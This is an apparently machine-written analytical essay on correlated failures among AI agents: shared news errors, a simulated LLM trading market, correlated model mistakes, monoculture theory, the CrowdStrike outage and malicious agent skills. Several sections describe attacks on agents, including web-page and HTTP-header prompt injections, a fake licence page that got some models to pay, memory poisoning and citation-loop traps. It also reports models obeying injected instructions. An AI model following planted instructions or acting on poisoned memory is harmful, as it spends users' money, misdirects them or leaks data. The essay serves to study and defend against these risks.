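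In September 2008 a 2002 *Chicago Tribune* story about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company appeared in a list of popular articles on the website of a Florida newspaper, the *Sun-Sentinel*. The story was accurate when it was published, but the airline had left bankruptcy in 2006. Google's crawler found the page, which did not show the original date, and Google News listed the story as new. On 8 September an employee of an investment newsletter found it in a search and posted a summary on Bloomberg's financial terminals. *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock* (Carvalho, Klagge and Moench, 2011) reports that the parent company's shares fell by as much as 76 per cent within minutes, before the Nasdaq exchange halted trading.

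The error entered at the indexing step because a date was missing, and nobody in the chain was lying. A crude check might not have caught it, since a trader who looked beyond Bloomberg could have found the story on Google News and taken it for confirmation, even though both had the same origin.

Although the correction came quickly, the shares closed 11.2 per cent down that day. Carvalho and colleagues estimated that the shares returned to a normal range only in the sixth trading session.

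On 23 April 2013 hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP), a news agency, and falsely posted that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell by about 1 per cent within minutes. Reuters put the S&P 500's temporary loss in value at about $136 billion. The AP and the White House denied the report, and prices recovered almost as fast as they had fallen. Many traders blamed programs that scan headlines and trade on them, although many people saw the tweet too.

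A rule such as "trust established news agencies" would have made things worse in the AP case. Waiting for a second outlet to confirm the explosions would have helped, but a trader who waits while others sell loses money if the news is true.

Both episodes ended fairly well because buyers could push the fallen prices back up, although investors who had sold at the bottom still lost money. A bank that has run out of cash has no similar way to recover the same day.

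### A market where every trader reads the same comments

The traders of 2008 and 2013 were a mixture of people and simple programs. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied language models instead. Their main evidence comes from a simulated market in a single asset, and they also tested seven models to see how alike their habits are.

The asset has a true value, which the researchers set. It starts at 100, jumps to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and drops to 90 after two thirds. In each round, AI agents see the recent prices, their own cash and holdings, and a slightly unreliable estimate of the true value. They then buy, sell or do nothing. The remaining traders, called noise traders, buy and sell at random. The price moves according to

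new price = old price + δ × (units bought − units sold) / number of traders

where δ sets how strongly orders affect the price. The measure of failure is the average gap between the price and the true value.

When there was no commentary, adding AI agents narrowed the gap between the asset's price and its true value. The agents noticed when the asset was too cheap and bought it, so the price followed the true value more closely than it did with noise traders alone. All the agents in a run used the same model and so behaved alike, but this did no harm because they were right about the asset's value.

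Ross and colleagues then gave every agent eight pieces of market commentary in every round. In the neutral version, the comments were generic and mixed, and the agents still priced the asset better than the noise traders. In the hostile version, all eight comments claimed that the estimate of the true value was 25–30 per cent too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. When AI agents made up the whole market, the pricing error rose to between five and seven times that of the noise traders.

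When the true value jumps from 100 to 120, an asset still priced at 100 is 20 too cheap. An agent that takes 25–30 per cent off the estimate values the asset at between 84 and 90, so it sells when it should buy. With neutral comments, every order from all three models pushed the price in the right direction. With hostile comments, only 68 per cent of orders did so for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which is worse than chance.

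The paper's mathematics explains why using different models would not automatically help. It splits each agent's error into a part shared with agents on the same model, a part shared with everybody in the same environment, and a part of its own. For two agents on different models, the error correlation ρ is then

ρ = variance of the environment's part / total variance

If the shared comments account for half the variance, ρ is 0.5 even between unrelated models. A million agents would then average out only about as well as two independent ones, by the formula for the effective number of agents.

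This is good evidence that a shared source can turn useful agents into harmful ones, but weaker evidence of how large the effect is. The market had one asset, and the researchers ran each condition only three times. The comments were unanimous and constant, whereas the false AP report lasted minutes. Most importantly, the comments told the agents how to trade, so the experiment was partly a test of obedience, closer to the fake licence key than to the old United Airlines story. It would be more informative about ordinary misinformation if the comments had made the false claim and left the agents to draw their own conclusions. Each run also used a single model, so the prediction about mixed populations remains theoretical.

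### Prompt injections on the open web

Khodayari and colleagues' scan gives the best estimate of how common prompt injections are. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts, or about eight pages per million. An agent that read 100 random pages a day would encounter one roughly every three and a half years.

Most of the injections look more like protests or jokes than crimes. The most common template was an instruction to the AI to return random numbers. Google, in *AI threats in the wild* (2026), also found mainly pranks, attempts to win better placement in AI answers and attempts to keep AI away. The few malicious examples it found were unsophisticated. The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the actual increase may be small.

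A newer scan looked at headers, which are lines that a web server sends with a page but browsers don't display. Andrews (2026), in *Prompt injection in HTTP headers*, a report for the security company Signals Corps, examined 217 million responses from September 2026 and found 30 sites that used headers for injection attempts, 22 of them as pranks. The scan was narrower than Khodayari and colleagues' because it ignored page text, and an agent is exposed only if its fetching tool passes headers to the model.

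The counts in all three scans are conservative, because the scans used public archives that omit most social media and can miss pages a site shows only to agents. Andrews found 139 sites whose headers recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, which a site must detect before it can show bots a different page. A false page that only agents see could also last longer, because no person would see it and complain.

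The risk of a common-mode failure depends on how many agents read the same injection, which the counts still don't measure. A million agents each reading 100 random pages a day would encounter injections about 800 times daily, scattered over many different pages. A single injection on a page that all million agents consult would produce a million encounters.

For now, injections seem to be more common in sources that fewer agents read. Khodayari and colleagues found that they were generally rarer on the 10,000 most popular sites, and that banking sites had comparatively few. Zscaler's fake documentation page ranked at the top of search results, but for the name of fictitious software, which very few agents would look up. Popular sites that let strangers post are probably the weak spot. In Khodayari and colleagues' sample, 2,124 injections were in material, such as job adverts, that outsiders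 had posted on just 25 hosts.

The average success rate also doesn't show whether agents would fail separately or together. In Khodayari and colleagues' tests, commercial models such as GPT followed the injected instruction in 5 of 800 trials, or about 0.6 per cent. At that rate, an injection read by a million agents would cause roughly 6,000 failures. But the researchers ran each combination of page, format and model only once. The figure could mean that every injection works on 0.6 per cent of agents. It could equally mean that most injections never work and about one in 160 works on nearly every agent with that model and format. In the second case, a single injection could make nearly all of a million such agents fail.

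In Zscaler's tests, whether an attack worked depended on the model and on what else it read. The company, which sells protection against such attacks, built an agent with a payment tool and no spending limit and tried it with 26 models. Four paid for the fake licence. A second website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and two models classified it as genuine in at least one test. When the agent also had the real DeBank site to compare, none did.

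A user's instructions can also undo a model's caution. Andrews reports that three Claude models ignored injected headers by default but obeyed them in seven of nine runs when the user had told them to follow the site's directions. That is a natural instruction to give an agent filling in a form.

### When the page has gone but the memory remains

Removing a false page stops new agents from reading it. It does nothing for agents that have already saved its contents.

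TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* (August 2026) describes a scenario by the security company Forcepoint. An assistant reads a web page about travel disruption, with invisible text naming "ABC Travel Support" as the official provider of emergency bookings. The assistant saves this as a fact. A month later the user's flight is cancelled, and the assistant recommends ABC Travel Support. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Instructions can persist in the same way. *MemoryDojo* (2026) gives the example of an agent that stores an instruction from an email as a user preference and applies it to all future invoices.

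The first stage of the attack can be very reliable. *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant false memories about the user, and succeeded in up to 99.8 per cent of attempts with GPT-5.5 and 95 per cent with Kimi K2.6. These figures cover only whether the assistant saved the memory. The assistant must also retrieve it later and act on it, and *MemoryDojo*, which compares five memory systems, found that success varied substantially between them. One well-known attack planted its records more than 95 per cent of the time, but TechRadar notes that it did so under idealised conditions.

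When agents save a false claim to memory, it can cause errors long after they read it. Suppose the travel page is online for one day and 100,000 agents save its claim. If one user in 200 has a flight cancelled in a given month, about 500 agents a month will recommend the fake company, on different days and in different cities. Each case would look like an isolated error. By the time anybody connected them, the page could be long gone, and the other agents that saved the claim would be hard to find unless they had recorded where each memory came from.

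Repair is harder too. A provider that runs its agents in its own cloud could in principle search every user's memory for the false claim, though users might object. Each OpenClaw user would have to find and delete the claim in their own agent's memory files.

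## Weaknesses shared by models

Suppose Bank X publishes an accurate notice that it will suspend withdrawals from 2 to 4 a.m. on Sunday to update its computers. A model that gives too much weight to the words "suspend withdrawals" might misread the notice as a sign that the bank is failing, and every agent running on that model might then try to move its user's money.

How far the mistake would spread depends on how alike the copies of one model are and on how often models from different companies make the same mistake.

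### Copies of one model

Agents that run on the same model use the same weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds to any input. Their answers can still differ, because most products choose each word partly at random and each agent's input includes its own user's instructions and memory. The same notice might therefore mislead some agents and not others.

Randomness alone does little to make the errors of a model's copies independent. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models repeatedly made rough numerical estimates. The errors of two answers had a correlation of about 0.91 when the answers came from the same model and 0.59 when they came from different models. By the formula for the effective number of agents, a million copies of one such model would average out about as well as 1.1 independent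 estimators, and a million agents with a correlation of 0.59 about as well as 1.7. On the least correlated of the study's four data sets, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.37, which are still equivalent to fewer than three independent estimators.

Retraining a model changes its mistakes more than asking it again does. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Two of the judges were trained from the same Qwen model by the same method, and differed only in the random numbers used during training. Their errors had a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. A provider that retrains its model could therefore change which notices the model misreads without reducing how many it misreads.

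### Different models, the same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of different models. It uses models' answers to exam questions on two public leaderboards and measures how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Overall agreement would have been a worse measure, because two good models agree on most questions simply by being right.

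When two of the 71 models on the HELM leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so choosing among them at random would have produced a match a third of the time. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the models matched 42 per cent of the time, against 13 per cent by chance. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

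Models can give the same wrong answer without sharing a defect. Some questions have one very tempting wrong answer, which would attract people too. Errors in the answer key can also make models appear to fail together, because the better models all give the right answer and are all marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of such errors on ten judges built from five small models. When they flipped up to 10 per cent of the reference answers, the average error correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. This is less reassuring for the best models, which make so few errors that a handful of faulty reference answers could account for many of them.

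*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* found that all 67 models it tested, from 21 providers, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 per cent of the problems, while the correlations between pairs of models would predict 2.3 per cent. But a faulty answer key or marking program may account for some of the 17. The study had already replaced one marking program because it mis-scored models that gave long answers.

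Forecasting largely avoids the problem of faulty answer keys, since an event usually either happens or doesn't. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. The correlation was 0.78 after excluding questions whose answers the models might have seen in training. Earlier research typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.77, three forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, compared with 1.9 to 2.5 at the human figures. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different questions, and because surprising events make every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction.

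Shared failures predate chatbots. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined commercial services from 2020 to 2022 that recognised spoken commands, emotions in faces or the sentiment of a text, comparing three companies' services for each task. On one set of recordings, the three services had error rates of 22, 26 and 47 per cent. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of the recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their errors had been independent.

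When one service improved, it did little for the people whom every service failed. Cases that both rivals also got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors it could have fixed, but only about 10 per cent of those it did fix. These cases weren't obviously hard, since the researchers had no difficulty labelling examples of faces that every service had misread.

### Better models make more similar mistakes

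A natural hope is that shared mistakes will disappear as models improve. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the opposite trend in how similar the remaining mistakes are. They sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Their measure builds on a simpler one:

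similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

In a simple version of the measure, two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they agree on 82 per cent of questions, with both right on 81 per cent and both wrong on 1 per cent. If they agree on 91 per cent instead, their similarity is 0.5, because 91 is halfway between 82 and 100. Goel and colleagues' version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability that each model gives to each option. Similarity rose with accuracy, and question difficulty explained little of the rise.

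Kim and colleagues found the same pattern in their analysis of HELM. Two models of average accuracy from different companies gave the same wrong answer to about 60 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The predicted figure rises to about 74 per cent when both models are one standard deviation more accurate than average.

These are exam questions, whereas personal agents make decisions. Ross and colleagues, who also ran the simulated market with hostile commentary, gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios. The scenarios varied the gap between an asset's price and its true value, the recent trend, the volatility and the analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers per scenario and subtracted the part of the trade that the price gap explained, which left the model's other trading habits, such as any tendency to follow a trend. They then calculated the correlation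 between these habits for each of the 21 pairs of models.

The correlation rose with the pair's average capability. Capability and shared provider together explained 47 to 58 per cent of the variation among pairs, depending on the measure of capability, but shared provider made no significant difference. Averaging even an unlimited number of such models would leave about half of a single model's variance, roughly the same as averaging two independent traders.

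The panel's 21 pairs are weaker evidence than 21 independent pairs would be, because they come from only seven models, each appearing in six pairs. One weak model with strange habits would lower six correlations and could produce much of the trend by itself. The panel is also too small to rule out a modest effect of provider. A shared habit is not necessarily a mistake, since following the analysts may sometimes be sensible. However, the result agrees with the much larger exam studies, which makes it more believable.

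Does a rising correlation mean that better models fail together more often? Not necessarily, because they also fail less. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, split the chance of a joint error into two parts. If two models have error rates p₁ and p₂ and error correlation ρ, then

probability that both are wrong = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

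The first part is what independent errors would produce, and the second comes from the correlation.

Hossain and colleagues found that five small judges had an average error rate of 34 per cent and an error correlation of 0.20, while GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average error rate of 8 per cent and a correlation of 0.56. By the formula, a typical pair of small judges is wrong together on 16 per cent of cases, and a typical pair of the stronger judges on just under 5 per cent. But when one judge is wrong, the chance that the other is also wrong is higher for the stronger judges, at about 60 per cent compared with 47 per cent for the small ones. If the same pattern holds for personal agents, better models would make fewer shared mistakes, but a larger share of their remaining mistakes would affect users of several providers at once.

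### Why different models err alike

Most large language models learn from overlapping collections of public text, so a misconception that is common on the web can reach all of them. This explanation for shared errors is plausible but hard to test, because companies rarely publish their training data.

Shared components are easier to see. Two of Meta's Llama models matched on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong in Kim and colleagues' comparison, which is unsurprising because one is a version of the other that can also read images. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, models with the same basic architecture also matched about 8 percentage points more often than others, after the researchers allowed for differences such as size and accuracy. If shared components were the main cause, models from different providers or families should make much less similar mistakes. The evidence for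 that is mixed:

| Study | Models | Task | Effect of a shared provider or family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | 71 | Exam questions | Same wrong answer about 2 points more often |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | 349 | Exam questions | Same wrong answer about 7 points more often |
| *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* | 15 | Exam questions | Correlation 0.53 within a family, 0.46 across |
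| Gorbett and colleagues | 15 | True or false claims | Correlation 0.36 within a family, 0.26 across |
| *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* | 15 | Rough estimates | No clear difference |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 | Choosing the better answer | Correlation 0.40 among Gemini models, 0.42 across providers |
| Ross and colleagues | 7 | Trading | No significant difference |

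The correlations in different rows aren't directly comparable, because the tasks and the definitions of an error differ. Gorbett and colleagues' figures, for example, come from the models' internal activity instead of their written answers. Within each row, though, the effect of belonging to the same family is small or absent. It can also matter less than the correlations suggest. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, both models in a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8 per cent of the time when they came from the same family, and 8.9 per cent when they came from different families.

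Tuning may also explain why models share weaknesses. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer trains it further to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer, and different companies use similar methods. Goel and colleagues found that the link between capability and similarity was stronger in models tuned to follow instructions. But when Hossain and colleagues tuned three small models with GRPO, a method that rewards good answers, and tested each with two kinds of prompt, the average error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. This is only modest evidence against the explanation, because light tuning of three small models is very different from what the largest companies do.

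Capable models may also converge because they get better at finding the same patterns in the world. Ross and colleagues mention this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, and note that other researchers have recently challenged it. Some of Hossain and colleagues' results fit it fairly well. The most capable models had an average error correlation of 0.42 with capable models from other providers, but only 0.07 with small models. The small models would probably share more of these errors if misconceptions in public text fully explained them. Adjusting for how difficult each question was for the small models barely changed the correlation among the capable ones.

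Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts. They used a compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers had in common, then removed the effects of length and character frequency. Pairs with less structure in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten sets of test questions, even after the researchers allowed for capability and for how similar the answers were in meaning. The association between structural difference and shared wrong answers was modest, at −0.22 on a scale where −1 would be perfect. It suggests that models can say different things and still have a common weakness, but it doesn't identify where the weakness comes from.

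### One trap, many models

An attacker who wants to reach users of several products needs an attack that transfers, meaning that it works on models it wasn't designed for. How well the same attack works varies widely between models, which is the best evidence against treating them all as a single model.

*How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that followed references through a collection of academic papers. The researchers added fake papers whose references formed a loop, and recorded how often an agent entered it. Gemini models wrote the fake papers, and all the models tested came from other companies. Of the five older models tested, Llama-3-70B entered the loop in 5.6 per cent of runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3 per cent, DeepSeek-V3 in 74.7 per cent, GPT-4o in 94.6 per cent and Qwen2.5-72B in 96.1 per cent.

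Llama's low figure is misleading because the model mostly avoided the trap by not doing the task. It opened a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and it entered the trap in 7 of those. When Zhan and colleagues counted only runs in which the agent had used its tools properly, the five models' entry rates ranged from 50.9 to 99.0 per cent.

Five newer models had a similar range, from 51.1 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 99.0 per cent for Qwen3.5. Each had only about 100 runs, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the exact figures matter less than the spread. The attack clearly worked on models from five companies, though much better on some than on others.

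The ranking also changed with the type of attack. In another test, the researchers replaced half of the passages that an agent retrieved with false ones and measured how often it gave a confidently wrong verdict. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, at 26.3 per cent, although GPT-5.2 had been slightly better at avoiding the loops. The newer models averaged 42.5 per cent, compared with 58.4 per cent for the older ones.

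Some attacks transfer much less. Only four of the 26 models in Zscaler's test paid for the fake software licence. Attackers can't assume that one attack will work on every model, though a model that resists one attack may still be vulnerable to another.

Entry rates alone don't show whether two models fail on the same tasks. Ignoring the few runs that timed out, at least half of the tasks must have sent both GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5 into the loop, because their rates add up to 150 per cent. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which entered on 51 and 58 per cent of tasks, could have overlapped on as few as 9 per cent or as many as 51 per cent. Suppose a million users were split evenly between those two models and all their agents read the same page. With the smallest overlap, failures would mostly occur at one provider at a time. With the largest, any page that sent GPT-5.2 into the loop would also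 send Claude Sonnet 4.6 into it.

### When everyone chooses the better model

People's choices can also increase the overlap. Many users who want the best agent will probably choose the same model, the most accurate one. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that such choices can leave everybody worse off, even without an attack and even if the shared system is more accurate than the alternatives.

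In one theoretical model of hiring, two firms each want to hire one person from the same group of applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm, which is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then choose in a random order, and each hires the highest applicant on its list who is still available.

In one example, two firms choose from three applicants. One applicant, the star, is worth 1 to either firm, and the other two are worth almost nothing. When a firm makes its own ranking, each pair of applicants in the wrong order halves the probability of that ranking, so the star comes first with probability 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or 57.1 per cent. With the shared algorithm, each such pair divides the probability by 2.2, so the star comes first 60.2 per cent of the time. A firm's chance of hiring the star is then as follows.

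| | Rival uses its own ranking | Rival uses the shared algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its own ranking | 44.2% | 43.1% |
| Firm uses the shared algorithm | 46.3% | 43.8% |

A firm improves its chances of hiring the star by adopting the algorithm, whatever its rival does. But when both firms adopt it, each has a 43.8 per cent chance, less than the 44.2 per cent each would have had if neither had adopted it.

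The loss comes from the second hire. If the first firm misses the star, a second firm with its own ranking finds the star 73 per cent of the time. With the algorithm's shared ranking, that falls to 69 per cent, because the second firm uses the same ranking that has just failed. The first firm misses less often with the shared ranking, but not by enough to compensate. The chance that either firm hires the star therefore falls from 88.4 to 87.6 per cent.

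The general theorem needs two conditions. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top applicant in each must on average be better than the second applicant in that same ranking. Second, a firm that chooses second must do better when its rival's ranking is less accurate. If both hold, then for any level of accuracy in the firms' own rankings, there is a more accurate shared algorithm that both firms will adopt even though they would do better if neither did.

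The proof starts from a shared algorithm just accurate enough that a firm whose rival uses it does equally well with the algorithm or with its own ranking. By the second condition, a firm using its own ranking does worse against this rival than against one with a less accurate ranking, so both firms would be better off if neither adopted the algorithm. Making the algorithm very slightly more accurate gives each firm a definite reason to adopt it, but both would still be better off if neither did.

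The same logic could apply to two people whose agents are looking for a flat. If both agents use the same model and it overlooks the best flat, neither person gets it. But the loss in the hiring example is only about 1 per cent, and Kleinberg and Raghavan calculated about 4 per cent in another case. Their conditions also do not always hold. In one standard model of ranking, sharing a ranking has no effect beyond that ranking's accuracy, and in another example, with 15 applicants, a firm does better by using the same ranking as its rival.

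Later work both strengthens and weakens the result. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) studies many firms hiring applicants who can choose between offers. If the firms judge applicants independently and very large errors are rare enough, they hire almost exclusively the best applicants as the number of firms grows. This holds even if each firm's judgment is poor, because a strong applicant needs only one firm to recognise their quality. With a shared algorithm, the firms together learn no more than one firm would, so their loss can be larger than in the original theorem.

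Applicants fare better in Peng and Garg's model. The number of jobs is fixed, so a shared algorithm changes which applicants are left out but not how many. Those who get a job get their first choice, because if one firm wants an applicant, all the others do too. Strong applicants whom the algorithm underrates lose the most.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea in a simulation using real résumés and job descriptions, in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms had chosen applicants at random, fewer than 1 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, around 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable for the job and rightly ranked low. If all the firms had used one model for the same job, the same quarter of applicants would have got every interview.

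Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, conclude that monoculture is less harmful than critics suppose, even though Raghavan co-wrote the original theorem. They argue that the theorem and Peng and Garg's model both compare a shared algorithm with fully independent judgments, which don't exist in practice. Human recruiters share biases, such as overrating attractive applicants, and different algorithms often learn from the same data. The measured correlations between language models support this. If the alternatives to a shared model would make many of the same mistakes, giving them up does less harm than the theorem suggests. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that firms have a reason to look for information their rivals lack, because it lets them find good people whom the shared algorithm missed.

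*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) showed that even when each firm chooses its ranking in its own interest, the total value of the people hired is at least half of the best achievable. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the original theorem.) Losing half would still be severe, and the limit can't be improved, because the loss comes close to half in some constructed cases. But this is the worst case across any number of firms and sources of advice, and the losses in the two-firm examples are far smaller, at about 1 and 4 per cent.

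The guarantee assumes that every ranking is more likely to put two applicants in the right order than the wrong one. It weakens if rankings can be systematically misleading, and the loss can be unlimited if there is no limit on how misleading they are. An algorithm that is right on average can still break this assumption in particular cases, just as a generally excellent model might misread Bank X's maintenance notice nearly every time.

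## Failures in popular tools, updates and services

An agent with a good model can still misjudge an accurate notice from Bank X if somebody has altered the tool that fetches it. The tool may come from a developer the agent's owner has never heard of, and it can change overnight without the owner doing anything.

### How one change reaches many agents

Many tools reach agents through registries, which are public catalogues where developers publish software for others to download. OpenClaw's registry for skills is ClawHub. Agent tools also come from older registries, such as npm for JavaScript packages and PyPI for Python packages.

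*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) counted 65,175 skills on ClawHub on 22 June 2026, almost twice as many as in March. Together they had 62.3 million downloads. The most popular 1 per cent received 21 per cent of these, an average of about 20,000 each, while half of all skills had 515 or fewer. Downloads also overstate the number of agents, because one owner can download a skill several times. Most bad skills would therefore reach hundreds of agents, and even a popular one would more likely reach tens of thousands than millions.

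Faults can spread further through updates and dependencies. Many programs update themselves without asking, so a tool that was safe when its owner chose it can become unsafe later. Programs also depend on other programs. A parcel-tracking skill might use a package that reads web pages, which in turn uses a package that handles dates. A fault in the date package could reach every agent that has the parcel skill or any other tool that uses the package, and few owners would know they had it. Developers can avoid unexpected changes by pinning a dependency, which means naming the exact version to install. Otherwise, the installer normally takes the newest version.

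A bad tool can do a lot of damage because it typically inherits the agent's permissions. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, points out that a malicious skill can act through accounts the agent is already logged in to. A phone's calculator app can't normally read the owner's email, but a calculator skill might be able to, depending on the agent's settings. Xiong and Zhang searched the text of 64,324 skills and found signs of shell commands (direct instructions to a computer's operating system) in 58 per cent. They matched wording and did not run the skills, so the figure gives an idea of what skills might make an agent do but doesn't show how many are dangerous.

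### Wrong results and no results

A tool can lose integrity, meaning that it does something wrong, or availability, meaning that it stops working. For example, a currency converter loses integrity if it uses last year's exchange rates and availability if its server goes down.

Agents usually notice when a tool is unavailable, because they get an error message or no reply. They can then try again, use another tool or tell the user. But a tool that has lost integrity may return a result that looks normal, so the agent carries on.

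Both kinds of failure can be malicious or accidental, and the difference matters most after someone discovers the problem. If it was an accident, the developer wants to fix it, and a new version often ends the harm. An attacker won't help with the repair, and removing a malicious tool doesn't recover the passwords it has already stolen.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

The best-documented case of one bad update disabling millions of machines is the CrowdStrike failure of 19 July 2024, which involved no attacker and no AI agents. CrowdStrike is a security company whose program Falcon watches for attacks on its customers' computers. New versions of Falcon go to early adopters first, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. Small data files with rules for spotting new attack techniques went out faster, without those stages. The bad update was one of these files,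 which CrowdStrike sent to Windows machines at 04:09 UTC, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Customers who had stayed on an older version of Falcon received it too, if that version was 7.11 or later.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to sensor version 7.11, released in February. It introduced a type of rule with 21 fields, but the sensor's code supplied values for only 20. This did no harm for months because every rule of this type, in testing and in real use, accepted anything in the 21st field. One of the new rules in July required a particular value there. When the sensor tried to check that value, it read past the end of its list in memory and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's program for checking rules before release had approved the file because it was written as if the sensor supplied 21 values.

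Shorthill and colleagues described this combination of hidden defect and trigger. Some machines could have had the defect for nearly five months before the update delivered the trigger. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes after releasing it. Computers that were switched off for all 78 minutes were unaffected, as were those running Mac or Linux.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that CrowdStrike's update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1 per cent of all Windows devices. The disruption was still broad, because many organisations that run critical services used CrowdStrike. A provider's market share can therefore be a poor guide to the damage its failure would do. A fault in 1 per cent of all personal agents would be far more serious for Bank X if most of the affected agents belonged to its depositors.

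Withdrawing the file did not repair the machines that already had it. Part of Falcon loads early when Windows starts, so an affected computer could crash again each time it restarted. Microsoft's *CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows endpoints* reports that some customers recovered by restarting repeatedly, presumably because their computers sometimes fetched the corrected file before crashing. Owners could also repair a computer manually by starting it in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and deleting the bad file. Some needed a BitLocker recovery key, the code that unlocks an encrypted disk.

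Microsoft's *New recovery tool to help with CrowdStrike issue impacting Windows devices* (2024) describes a program that automated most of these steps, but somebody still had to start each machine from a USB stick or over a local network. If each repair took 15 minutes, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours. About 99 per cent of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days after the faulty update, which CrowdStrike had withdrawn in little more than an hour.

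Muse alone has more accounts than the number of devices that failed in the CrowdStrike outage. However, Muse and Dots mostly run on their providers' cloud computers, where the providers could probably restore an earlier version for everyone. A bad OpenClaw update that stopped the program from starting would be more like the CrowdStrike outage, except that most of the people making repairs would have no IT department.

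### Malicious skills on ClawHub

In late January 2026 the security company Koi began examining all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi (2026) judged 341 malicious and attributed 335 to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills posed as products such as cryptocurrency trackers, YouTube tools and automatic updaters. Users who followed their instructions first installed another program, which was malware. The Mac version stole saved passwords, browser data and files, and could take data from more than 60 kinds of cryptocurrency wallet.

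Two owners could have installed seemingly unrelated skills, such as a YouTube summariser and a wallet tracker, and ended up with the same malware. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) cites an analysis that had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts by 5 February, 677 of them to one account. An attacker needed only an instruction file and an account more than a week old to publish a skill.

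Other counts vary a good deal because they cover different dates and use different standards of proof. By 16 February Koi had found 824 malicious skills among more than 10,700. *MalSkillBench* (2026) collected 703, of which 86 per cent used a fake prerequisite. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (2026) confirmed 76 by hand, but its researchers did not have time to check everything their scanner had flagged.

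None of them is a count of victims. Download figures are little help, partly because the attackers inflated them to rank their skills above legitimate ones. Downloading a skill also usually caused harm only if the user or the agent then installed the fake prerequisite. It is unclear how long the skills were available before Koi disclosed the campaign on 1 February, but it was probably days or weeks, because OpenClaw had become popular only days earlier.

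OpenClaw responded by having VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, check every new skill and rescan all active skills daily. OpenClaw called this "not a silver bullet", because a skill can contain harmful instructions written in ordinary language without containing a virus. *MalSkills* (2026) later found 262 previously undisclosed malicious skills in three registries that had security checks, including ClawHub.

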